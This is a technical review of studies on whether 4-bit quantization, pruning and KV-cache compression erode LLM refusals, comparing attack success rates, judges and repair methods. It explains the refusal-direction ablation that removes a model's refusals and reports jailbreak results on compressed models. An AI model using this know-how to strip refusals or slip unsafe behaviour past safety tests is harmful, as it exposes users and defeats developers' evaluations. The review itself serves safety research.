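In June 2026, two papers reached opposite conclusions about whether 4-bit models still refuse harmful requests. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) found that quantization usually did not make models less safe. With AWQ at 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in seven of nine models. It rose clearly only in SmolLM3-3B, from 18.5 to 36.0 percent, and that model was the least safe before quantization.

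Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found that the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points in seven of eleven AWQ and GPTQ models, while measures of text quality stayed stable or improved. He argues that developers must still test a quantized model for safety even if it writes well. This fits von Rad and colleagues' rankings, in which safety and capability were not correlated.

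| | Prasad and Pal | Kadadekar |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 9, from six families | 6, from four families, up to 7.6 billion parameters |
| 4-bit versions | Standard AWQ | 5 AWQ and 6 GPTQ, made for the study with default settings |
| Size of test | About 2,000 responses per setting | 220 harmful prompts per version |
| Choice of tokens | Six temperatures from 0 to 1 | Always the most probable token |
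| Main measure | Attack success rate | Refusal rate by keyword matching |
| Judges | Six models together | Gemma 3 12B, with a check by Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Result | Attack success unchanged or lower in 7 of 9 | Refusals down 12 to 68 points with stable quality in 7 of 11 |

### Which differences could explain the conflict?

The choice of models probably does not fully explain the conflict. Prasad and Pal saw clear damage only in the model that was least safe before compression, but Kadadekar's largest losses were in Llama 3.2 1B, which refused 94 percent of the prompts before compression. Temperature does not explain the conflict either, because Prasad and Pal's six temperature settings included the one Kadadekar used.

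The way refusals were counted explains part of it. Kadadekar names Gemma 3 12B as his main judge, but the headline losses match the keyword results in Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), which describes the same experiments in more detail. The report also gives refusal rates according to model judges:

| Model | Method | Keywords, original | Keywords, compressed | Judge, original | Judge, compressed |
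|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | 93.6% | 31.8% | 100% | 62.6% |
| | GPTQ | 93.6% | 25.5% | 100% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | 76.4% | 53.6% | 100% | 77.3% |
| | GPTQ | 76.4% | 55.5% | 100% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | AWQ | 84.1% | 59.5% | 91.8% | 75.5% |
| | GPTQ | 84.1% | 36.4% | 91.8% | 62.3% |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | 58.6% | 3.2% | 70.0% | 41.9% |

The keyword list missed many refusals, especially after compression changed their wording. It also missed most refusals by the original Mistral 7B, counting refusals on 23.6 percent of the prompts, while the judge counted them on 91.3 percent. *Conclusive Report 134-137*, from the same project, found that agreement between automated classifiers and model judges was 0.147 overall and 0.013 on AdvBench, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

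Even so, the judged losses in the table range from 16 to 44 points. Some of these losses may come from a change of judge. According to the report, Qwen2.5 7B judged the first set of Llama models, including the originals, while Gemma judged the AWQ and GPTQ versions. In Kadadekar's favour, Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 responses and agreed with the main judge on 89.9 percent of them. It did not overturn any of the cases in which refusals fell while quality held.

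Differences in software are a more serious problem. Banterhearts ran the original models in Ollama, a program for running models locally, and the AWQ and GPTQ versions in Hugging Face's Transformers library. Any difference in how the two programs present a prompt would look like an effect of quantization. Hua and colleagues cite evidence that leaving out a model's chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's, can make it produce unsafe text. Banterhearts states that the templates were the same, but testing a 16-bit original in Transformers would have shown whether the software affected the results.

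The results are consistent with a software problem. Ollama also ran versions in llama.cpp's own formats, and by the judge's count, the 4-bit Q4_K_M versions changed refusal rates by less than three points. By the keyword count, Phi-2 refused 55 percent of prompts in a 2.5-bit llama.cpp format but only 3.2 percent with 4-bit GPTQ in Transformers. It would be surprising if the much coarser version really preserved refusals so much better, though the methods also round weights differently.

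Some of the AWQ and GPTQ versions may have been faulty. Quantization raised Llama 3.2 1B's score by more than eight points on Kadadekar's quality measure, which compares a model's text with a reference answer. *Technical Report 125 v3*, from the same project, attributes this gain to degenerate output with more repetition. The model's quality therefore did not hold up despite the higher score, and reading a few of its answers might have revealed the damage.

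### The same model in different 4-bit versions

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, discusses both studies and offers another reason such tests disagree. Each 4-bit version has its own pattern of rounding errors, which can make a model more or less willing to comply. Kaya tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, comparing almost every version with an original run in the same software.

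Simple 4-bit rounding made Qwen2.5 3B more likely to produce harmful text under one kind of attack, raising the rate from 18.0 to 24.2 percent. But it made Llama 3.2 3B less likely to comply with a set of 400 jailbreak prompts, lowering the rate from 45.0 to 34.8 percent. Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test.

To learn whether the direction depended on the exact errors, Kaya modified the original weights W to

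W + a · E

where E is the rounding error of the 4-bit version. Setting a to 1 reproduces that version, and setting it to −1 reverses every error without changing its size. Kaya also tried random errors of the same size and other quantization methods. The table gives the change in compliance, in percentage points, on the test where each model had shifted:

| Version | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
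| Simple 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Errors reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | – | −5.2 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| Simple 8-bit rounding | +0.7 | −1.3 |

Reversing the errors appeared to reverse the effect in both models, although neither reversed result was statistically significant on its own. Random errors had almost no effect on average, but individual ones changed Llama's compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, so errors need not come from quantization to shift compliance by several points. The direction of the change depends on the particular version and is weak evidence about 4-bit models in general.

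These results conflict with Kadadekar's for Llama 3.2 3B. He found that AWQ and GPTQ each reduced refusals by more than 20 points, while Kaya found no significant change with AWQ and fewer harmful answers with GPTQ. The two studies used different prompts, group sizes and quantization software. Still, a gap this large suggests that something in Kadadekar's setup or files caused much of the drop in refusals. Kaya did not test a 1-billion-parameter model, which could be more fragile.

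Kaya also left a faulty GPTQ file of Qwen2.5 3B out of the comparison. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had risen about 11,000-fold, so including it as a normal GPTQ model would have produced a misleading safety result.

The 4-bit Llama also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so its lower compliance did not mean that it had become better at recognizing harm. Its refusal rate for plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed.

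The change in Llama would not have shown up in perplexity either. At a = ½, the model predicted text almost exactly as well as the original, but its rate of complying with jailbreak prompts was already 5.8 points lower.

The size of these shifts is uncertain. An automatic judge provided most of the labels. On the test where Qwen shifted, Kaya's labels gave an increase of 19.4 points (95 percent interval 6.0 to 33.4) instead of 6.2. Many replies reached the length limit just as the model began to comply, and Kaya counted more of those as harmful than the judge did.

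### Temperature and compressed memory

A model's refusals can also vary without compression. Temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often a model's decision on the same harmful prompt changed between runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 5.1 percent at temperature 0 to 23.6 percent at temperature 1.

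Prasad and Pal found instability of up to 53 percent in vulnerable models at temperature 1, even when the average attack success rate changed only modestly. A safety test that samples one response per prompt can therefore miss harmful answers that a user would get by asking again. Quantization and high temperature together generally did no more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

Many systems that serve language models quantize the key-value cache as well as the weights. This cache stores information about earlier tokens so that the model does not have to recompute it. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tested this on eleven models and found no precision that was safe for all of them. Mistral-7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3 percent. Magnitude pruning, Wanda, LLM.int8() and AWQ do not compress the cache, so a model that passed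 a safety test with 4-bit weights may refuse less often on a server that also quantizes the cache.

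## Why does pruning disturb refusals, and can safety data or later repair preserve them?

Much of a chat model's refusal behaviour depends on one direction in its activations. Chhabra and Khalili found that quantization left this direction almost unchanged, while pruning usually shifted it. They conclude that this shift makes pruned models less safe, but their attack results don't fit this explanation well. Calibrating Wanda on examples of refusals seems to have helped preserve refusals, and repairs after pruning brought further gains, though most of these gains are small or hard to interpret.

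### The refusal direction

For each token, a transformer passes a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, from block to block. A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that moving this point along one direction makes a chat model more or less likely to refuse.

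To find the direction, they ran harmful and harmless requests through the model and averaged the activations for each kind at the same layer and token position. The difference between the averages is a candidate direction:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

The token positions are those after the user's instruction, just before the reply begins. Every combination of layer and position gives a candidate, so a model with 32 layers and five such positions has 160. Two tests on further requests determine which candidate works best:

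1. Directional ablation removes the part of every activation that lies along r, at all layers and positions. The model should then stop refusing harmful requests.
2. Activation addition adds r to the activations at the layer it came from. The model should then start refusing harmless requests.

With r̂ for r rescaled to length 1, ablation changes an activation x to

x′ = x − r̂ · (r̂ᵀx)

Suppose that each activation has only two numbers and that the averages are [4, 3] for harmful requests and [1, −1] for harmless ones. Then r is [3, 4], which has length 5, and r̂ is [0.6, 0.8]. The activation [2, 1] has a component of 0.6 · 2 + 0.8 · 1 = 2 along r̂. Ablation changes it to [0.8, −0.6], which has a component of zero along r̂.

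The chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the refusal direction largely removed the models' ability to refuse.

Later work found that describing refusal with a single direction is a simplification. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), one group found families of directions that can each control refusal. Another group separated a direction for recognizing harm from one for refusing, so a model can recognize that a request is harmful and still answer it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differ, although steering a model along any of them has similar effects.

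### What compression does to the direction

Chhabra and Khalili compressed Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct with magnitude pruning, Wanda, LLM.int8() and AWQ. For each version, they calculated candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then used another 32 of each to choose among the candidates. They left out magnitude-pruned Llama 3 because it had lost too much general ability.

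They calibrated Wanda on two different sets of text:

- **Refusals.** They gave Llama 2 7B Chat 420 harmful requests from AdvBench and kept each request it declined, together with its response. They held back AdvBench's first 100 requests for testing.
- **Ordinary instructions.** They took a cleaned version of Alpaca and removed safety-related prompts by searching for sensitive phrases.

AWQ used text from the Pile.

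In every compressed model, a single direction still controlled refusal. Ablating it made attacks succeed more often, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. Pruning had therefore not destroyed the mechanism, but the best direction often came from a different place in the model.

To compare the compressed model's direction r′ with the original r, Chhabra and Khalili used cosine similarity:

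cos = (r · r′) / (|r| · |r′|)

A value of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles. In the table, position −1 is the last token before the reply and −5 is the fifth from last.

| Model | Version | Layer | Position | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 14 | −1 | 1 |
| | LLM.int8() | 14 | −1 | 0.996 |
| | AWQ | 14 | −1 | 0.996 |
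| | Wanda, ordinary instructions | 14 | −5 | 0.539 |
| | Wanda, refusals | 12 | −5 | 0.351 |
| | Magnitude | 12 | −5 | 0.337 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 12 | −5 | 1 |
| | LLM.int8() | 12 | −5 | 0.990 |
| | AWQ | 12 | −5 | 0.994 |
| | Wanda, ordinary instructions | 12 | −5 | 0.902 |
| | Wanda, refusals | 13 | −5 | 0.732 |

The paper gives the original Llama 3 position as −5 in three rows of its results and −1 in the fourth, which is probably a misprint.

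The lowest similarities are between directions from different layers or positions. Even an uncompressed model may represent refusal differently at layer 12 than at layer 14, so these figures mix the effect of pruning with the effect of changing layer or position. Because the selection uses only 32 requests of each kind, a small change in the scores could also change which candidate is selected. A better test would compare the original and pruned models at the same layer and position, and measure how much the original model's directions differ across layers and positions.

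Only one pruned model allows a direct comparison. In Llama 3, Wanda calibrated on ordinary instructions turned the direction by about 26 degrees, versus 6 to 8 degrees for the two quantized versions. Even the larger turn from pruning is far below the 70 degrees that a similarity of 0.34 implies.

Pruning half the weights changes the model more than rounding does, which is a simple reason for the difference. For normally distributed weights, pruning the smallest half removes about 7 percent of their total squared size. Kuzmin and colleagues calculate that 4-bit rounding causes an error of only about 1 percent. The refusal direction may have moved because the whole model changed, rather than because pruning affects refusals especially strongly.

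### Attacks on the pruned models

Chhabra and Khalili tested the original and pruned models on the 100 AdvBench requests they had held back, both plainly worded and under their two kinds of attack, added text and altered settings. With altered settings, they sampled five responses per request, with and without the chat markers around the user's message. The table gives attack success rates:

| Version | Plain | Added text | Altered settings, no markers | Altered settings, markers |
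|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | 16% | 9% | 27.0% | 0.6% |
| Wanda, refusals | 17% | 13% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Wanda, ordinary instructions | 17% | 24% | 31.6% | 2.2% |
| Magnitude | 60% | 35% | 49.6% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3, original | 1% | 1% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| Wanda, refusals | 1% | 4% | 7.6% | 7.0% |
| Wanda, ordinary instructions | 4% | 13% | 12.0% | 11.2% |

As the paper describes it, the plain test also left out the chat markers, which probably explains why the original Llama 2 failed to refuse 16 percent of plainly worded harmful requests. With altered settings, attacks on the magnitude-pruned model succeeded 49.6 percent of the time without the markers and 1.0 percent with them. That model's 60 percent rate on plain requests is therefore a poor guide to how it would behave in an ordinary chat program, even apart from the fact that phrase matching counts broken text as a successful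 attack.

### Does the moved direction explain the lost refusals?

In both Llama models, calibrating Wanda on refusals moved the refusal direction further than calibrating on ordinary instructions did, but fewer attacks succeeded. With added text, the success rate for Llama 2 was 13 percent after calibration on refusals and 24 percent after calibration on ordinary instructions. For Llama 3, the rates were 4 percent and 13 percent. This is the opposite of what we would expect if moving the refusal direction made models less safe.

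Magnitude pruning is another counterexample. It left Llama 2's refusal direction with a similarity of 0.337 to the original, almost the same as the 0.351 for Wanda calibrated on refusals, but the success rates on plain requests were 60 percent for magnitude pruning and 17 percent for Wanda. Similarity to the original direction therefore does not predict how often a pruned model refuses, at least among these five models.

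The attack results also include no quantized models. Chhabra and Khalili rely on earlier studies for the claim that quantized models are safer, then link this to the models' stable refusal directions. That link may not be causal, because greater overall damage from pruning could both make models less safe and make their refusal directions less stable.

The effect of pruning on refusals also depends on which weights it removes. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed about 0.001 percent or less of a model's weights, chosen for their role in producing harmful answers. The model then refused more often.

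### Does calibrating on refusals help?

The lower attack rates suggest that calibrating on refusal examples helped protect weights involved in refusing. Wanda tends to keep weights whose inputs are large on the calibration text, so when that text contains refusals, it is more likely to keep weights that are active when the model refuses. The differences between the two calibration sets are near the limit of what 100 prompts can detect, but calibrating on refusals gave a lower or equal attack rate in all eight comparisons.

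Calibrating on refusals instead of ordinary instructions reduced general ability slightly. On five multiple-choice or yes-or-no tests, Llama 2 averaged 59.5 percent with refusals and 61.2 percent with ordinary instructions. For Llama 3, the averages were 61.4 and 61.7 percent.

The calibration and test requests both came from AdvBench, so this protection may be weaker against other kinds of harmful requests. Calibrating on text in which the model always refuses might also make it refuse harmless requests, which these attack tests cannot detect.

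### Refusals in a vision-language model

A vision-language model answers questions about images as well as text. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, compressed one such model, LLaVA-v1.6-13B, and tested it on 420 harmful inputs. In some the harmful part was the text, in others the image, and in others it was text written inside the image. Claude Haiku 4.5 sorted the responses into genuine refusals, compliance and incoherent output:

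| Version | Genuine refusal | Compliance | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 61.0% | 0% |
| NF4, 4 bits | 33.9% | 64.2% | 1.9% |
| Wanda, 10% | 37.0% | 61.6% | 1.4% |
| Wanda, 20% | 35.6% | 62.3% | 2.1% |
| Wanda, 30% | 31.7% | 64.4% | 3.8% |
| Wanda, 50% | 22.0% | 56.1% | 22.0% |

Refusals declined gradually up to 30 percent sparsity and then fell sharply somewhere between 30 and 50 percent. At 50 percent, the model gave fewer harmful answers than the original because more than a fifth of its output made no sense. Counting every response without a refusal as a successful attack would have shown an increase in the success rate from 61 to 78 percent. Among coherent responses, compliance rose from 61 to 72 percent, so the model also refused less often when its output made sense.

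The 4-bit model lost about five points of genuine refusal, less than Wanda lost at 30 percent sparsity and more than it lost at 20 percent. This small loss could be due to chance. The original model also complied with most harmful inputs, so it had fewer refusals to lose than a well-defended chat model.

Elluru and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model responsible for refusing. They replaced each part's activations on a harmful input with its activations on a matching harmless one, and measured the change in the relative likelihood of words such as "Sorry" and "Sure". The projector, which converts image features into inputs for the language model, had the largest effect. Attention parts in layers 13 to 16 and feed-forward parts in layers 17 and 19 had the next largest.

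Pruning these parts did no special harm to refusals. When Wanda removed half the weights from only the 30 most influential parts, the model refused 32.5 percent of harmful inputs, compared with an average of 32.6 percent over ten trials with 30 randomly chosen parts. Pruning only the projector left the rate at 35.8 percent, even though it had ranked first.

Elluru and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on a pathway spread across the middle layers, which survives local damage but not heavy pruning of the whole model. However, their test removed only half the weights in each part, and Wanda is designed to keep the most important ones. The individual parts may therefore matter more than the results suggest.

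Pruning also seems to change the direction of internal features more than quantization does. In two other vision-language models, Elluru and colleagues matched features in the image-processing part before and after compression. The cosine similarity of the matched features averaged 0.10 and 0.47 after Wanda at 50 percent sparsity, compared with 0.69 and 0.73 after simple 4-bit quantization.

Evidence from text models suggests less change. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into learned features. After Wanda had removed half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, autoencoders trained on the original models described the pruned models' activations only slightly less well than autoencoders trained on the pruned models themselves. This suggests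 that pruning did not strongly rotate most features. Neither result concerns refusal in particular.

### Strengthening the refusal direction after pruning

Chhabra and Khalili propose a repair called Artificially Inducing Refusal Direction, or AIRD. It takes the refusal direction r from the original model and changes two matrices in the corresponding layer of the pruned model, the attention output matrix and the feed-forward output matrix:

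W_new = W + α · r · rᵀ · W

AIRD resembles directional ablation with the sign reversed. It multiplies the output's component along the refusal direction r by 1 + α|r|² instead of removing it. In the two-number example, r is [3, 4] and |r|² is 25. With α = 0.01, an output of [2, 1] becomes [2.3, 1.4], and its component along r rises from 2 to 2.5. If the pruned matrix's output for a request has no component along r, AIRD leaves that output unchanged.

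The method needs no training. Chhabra and Khalili used α = 0.01 for the feed-forward matrix and 0.02 for the attention matrix. They report the gains as relative changes, which can look larger than they are. The relative changes for Llama 2 correspond to these attack success rates:

| Llama 2 version | Plain, before | Plain, after | Added text, before | Added text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, refusals | 17% | about 10% | 13% | about 11% |
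| Wanda, ordinary instructions | 17% | about 14% | 24% | about 14% |
| Magnitude | 60% | about 48% | 35% | about 30% |

The largest reported reduction, 41 percent, is a drop of 7 to 10 successful attacks among 100. Most changes were improvements, but the magnitude-pruned model remained far less safe than the original on these tests, and one of its other attack rates rose slightly.

The Llama 3 figures contain at least one error. The paper reports an 18.4 percent reduction in successful plain attacks for the version calibrated on refusals, but only 1 of 100 attacks had succeeded before the repair, so any reduction would have to be 100 percent.

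AIRD changed the average score on the five tests of general ability by at most 0.7 points. Those tests do not involve refusing, so they could not show whether the repaired models had started to refuse harmless requests. The repair also fills in the zeros in the two matrices it changes. In Llama 3 8B, these matrices hold about 1 percent of the weights in the blocks' linear layers, so the effect on overall sparsity is small.

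### Quantizing towards the chat model

Developers usually make a chat model by training a base model, which only predicts text, to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps the quantized model close to the chat model and pushes it away from the base model.

It builds on OSTQuant, which scales and rotates a model's channels before rounding so that outliers do less damage. Alignment-Aware Quantization adjusts these scalings and rotations to minimize

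L = KL(p_chat ‖ p_quantized) − α · KL(p_base ‖ p_quantized)

The first term covers the 500 tokens to which the chat model assigns the highest probabilities. The second covers the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the chat and base models. For example, if the chat model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.8 and the base model gives it 0.05, the second term will include that token. Restricting this term keeps the method stable. With α = 1, applying both terms to the whole vocabulary raised the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B to about 69,000, compared with 8.43 for the restricted version.

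Wee and colleagues set α to 0.75 and calibrated on 128 samples of Wikipedia text. They stored both weights and activations in 4 bits (W4A4). The table gives accuracy on SafetyBench, the multiple-choice test of safety knowledge:

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, 16 bits | 62.6% | 50.0% | 59.8% |
| Base model, 16 bits | 50.3% | 42.7% | 56.1% |
| Round-to-nearest | 37.5% | 35.9% | 38.3% |
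| OSTQuant | 57.5% | 48.9% | 57.1% |
| Alignment-Aware Quantization | 60.1% | 49.7% | 57.8% |

For Llama 3.1, the method recovered about half of the accuracy that OSTQuant had lost. Perplexity rose slightly, from 8.29 to 8.41. Quantizing Llama 2 7B took 26 minutes on one A100, compared with 22 for OSTQuant.

Part of the 2.6-point gain on Llama 3.1 may come from choosing favourable settings. With other values of α between 0.1 and 1, the score ranged from 58.1 to 59.0 percent. It also varied irregularly with the number of tokens in the second term. Wee and colleagues' settings gave the highest score in both comparisons, which used the same benchmark as the reported result.

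SafetyBench is also a weak test of refusal. Kharinaev and colleagues found that a Llama model modified to stop refusing scored as well on it as the original. Wee and colleagues also tested Qwen2 7B's responses to AdvBench attacks, and their method had the best combination of attack resistance and SafetyBench accuracy. But Wikipedia text contains few requests that a model should refuse, so the difference between the chat and base models on it may reflect style as much as safety. The method needs access to the base model, and its benefit for AWQ is unknown.

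### Keeping safety-critical weights in 16 bits

Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, instead leave some weights unrounded. They estimate how sensitive safety is to each weight from the average squared gradient of a loss on AdvBench, and subtract the same measure for ordinary instructions:

safety score = I_safe − β · I_general

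A high score means the weight matters more for safety than for general ability. They calculate a similar score for fairness from pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, and add the two scores. The weights with the highest totals stay in 16 bits, and AWQ quantizes the rest to 4 bits.

They tested three chat models on 315 harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic, with β = 1 and 60 percent of the weights protected. A judge labelled each response safe, unsafe or invalid, where invalid means incomprehensible or irrelevant. The table gives the share of safe responses, averaged over three runs:

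| Model | Language | Original | LLM.int8() | AWQ | AWQ, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | English | 92.9% | 93.1% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| | Korean | 50.9% | 49.8% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
| | Arabic | 57.1% | 58.8% | 56.0% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 83.3% | 83.1% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| | Korean | 15.2% | 13.3% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| | Arabic | 31.9% | 28.3% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | English | 87.1% | 88.1% | 87.7% | 88.6% |
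| | Korean | 81.3% | 81.8% | 80.2% | 90.1% |
| | Arabic | 81.4% | 81.8% | 77.6% | 89.1% |

AWQ lowered the share of safe responses in Korean and Arabic for all three models, while the share in English changed little or improved for two of them. Models compressed with LLM.int8() stayed closer to the originals. Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that quantization harms safety more outside English, but a lower share of safe responses does not always mean more harmful ones. With AWQ, Llama's unsafe responses in Korean fell from 26.3 to 22.4 percent, while invalid ones rose from 58.1 to 67.6 percent as the model became less able to give a sensible answer.

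The same model's gains from protection are hard to interpret. Keeping some of the original weights should at best reproduce the original's behaviour, yet the share of safe Korean responses rose from 15.2 percent in the original to 66.1 percent in the protected version. Either combining rounded and unrounded weights changed the model in some other way, or the two tests differed. The smaller gains for Gemma and Qwen are more plausible, but their protected versions also scored higher than the originals.

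Protection also makes the model much larger. With 60 percent of the weights in 16 bits and the rest in 4, the average is

0.6 · 16 + 0.4 · 4 = 11.2 bits per weight

This does not count step sizes or the record of which weights use which format. LLM.int8() uses about 8 bits per weight and already preserved safety well in these tests, so it would be the better choice unless protecting fewer weights is enough. Protecting weights also brings back the mixed number formats that AWQ's scaling was meant to avoid.

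Al Hakim and colleagues tried protecting smaller shares of the weights on Llama 3.1. On HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests, attacks succeeded 9.0 percent of the time with ordinary AWQ, 7.3 percent with 60 percent of the weights protected and 6.7 percent with 20 percent protected. The version with 20 percent protected averages 6.4 bits per weight, but its SafetyBench accuracy was 73.8 percent, compared with 75.9 percent for ordinary AWQ. Its improvement on HEx-PHI is about seven fewer successful attacks out of 300, too few to show that protecting 20 percent of the weights makes the model safer.
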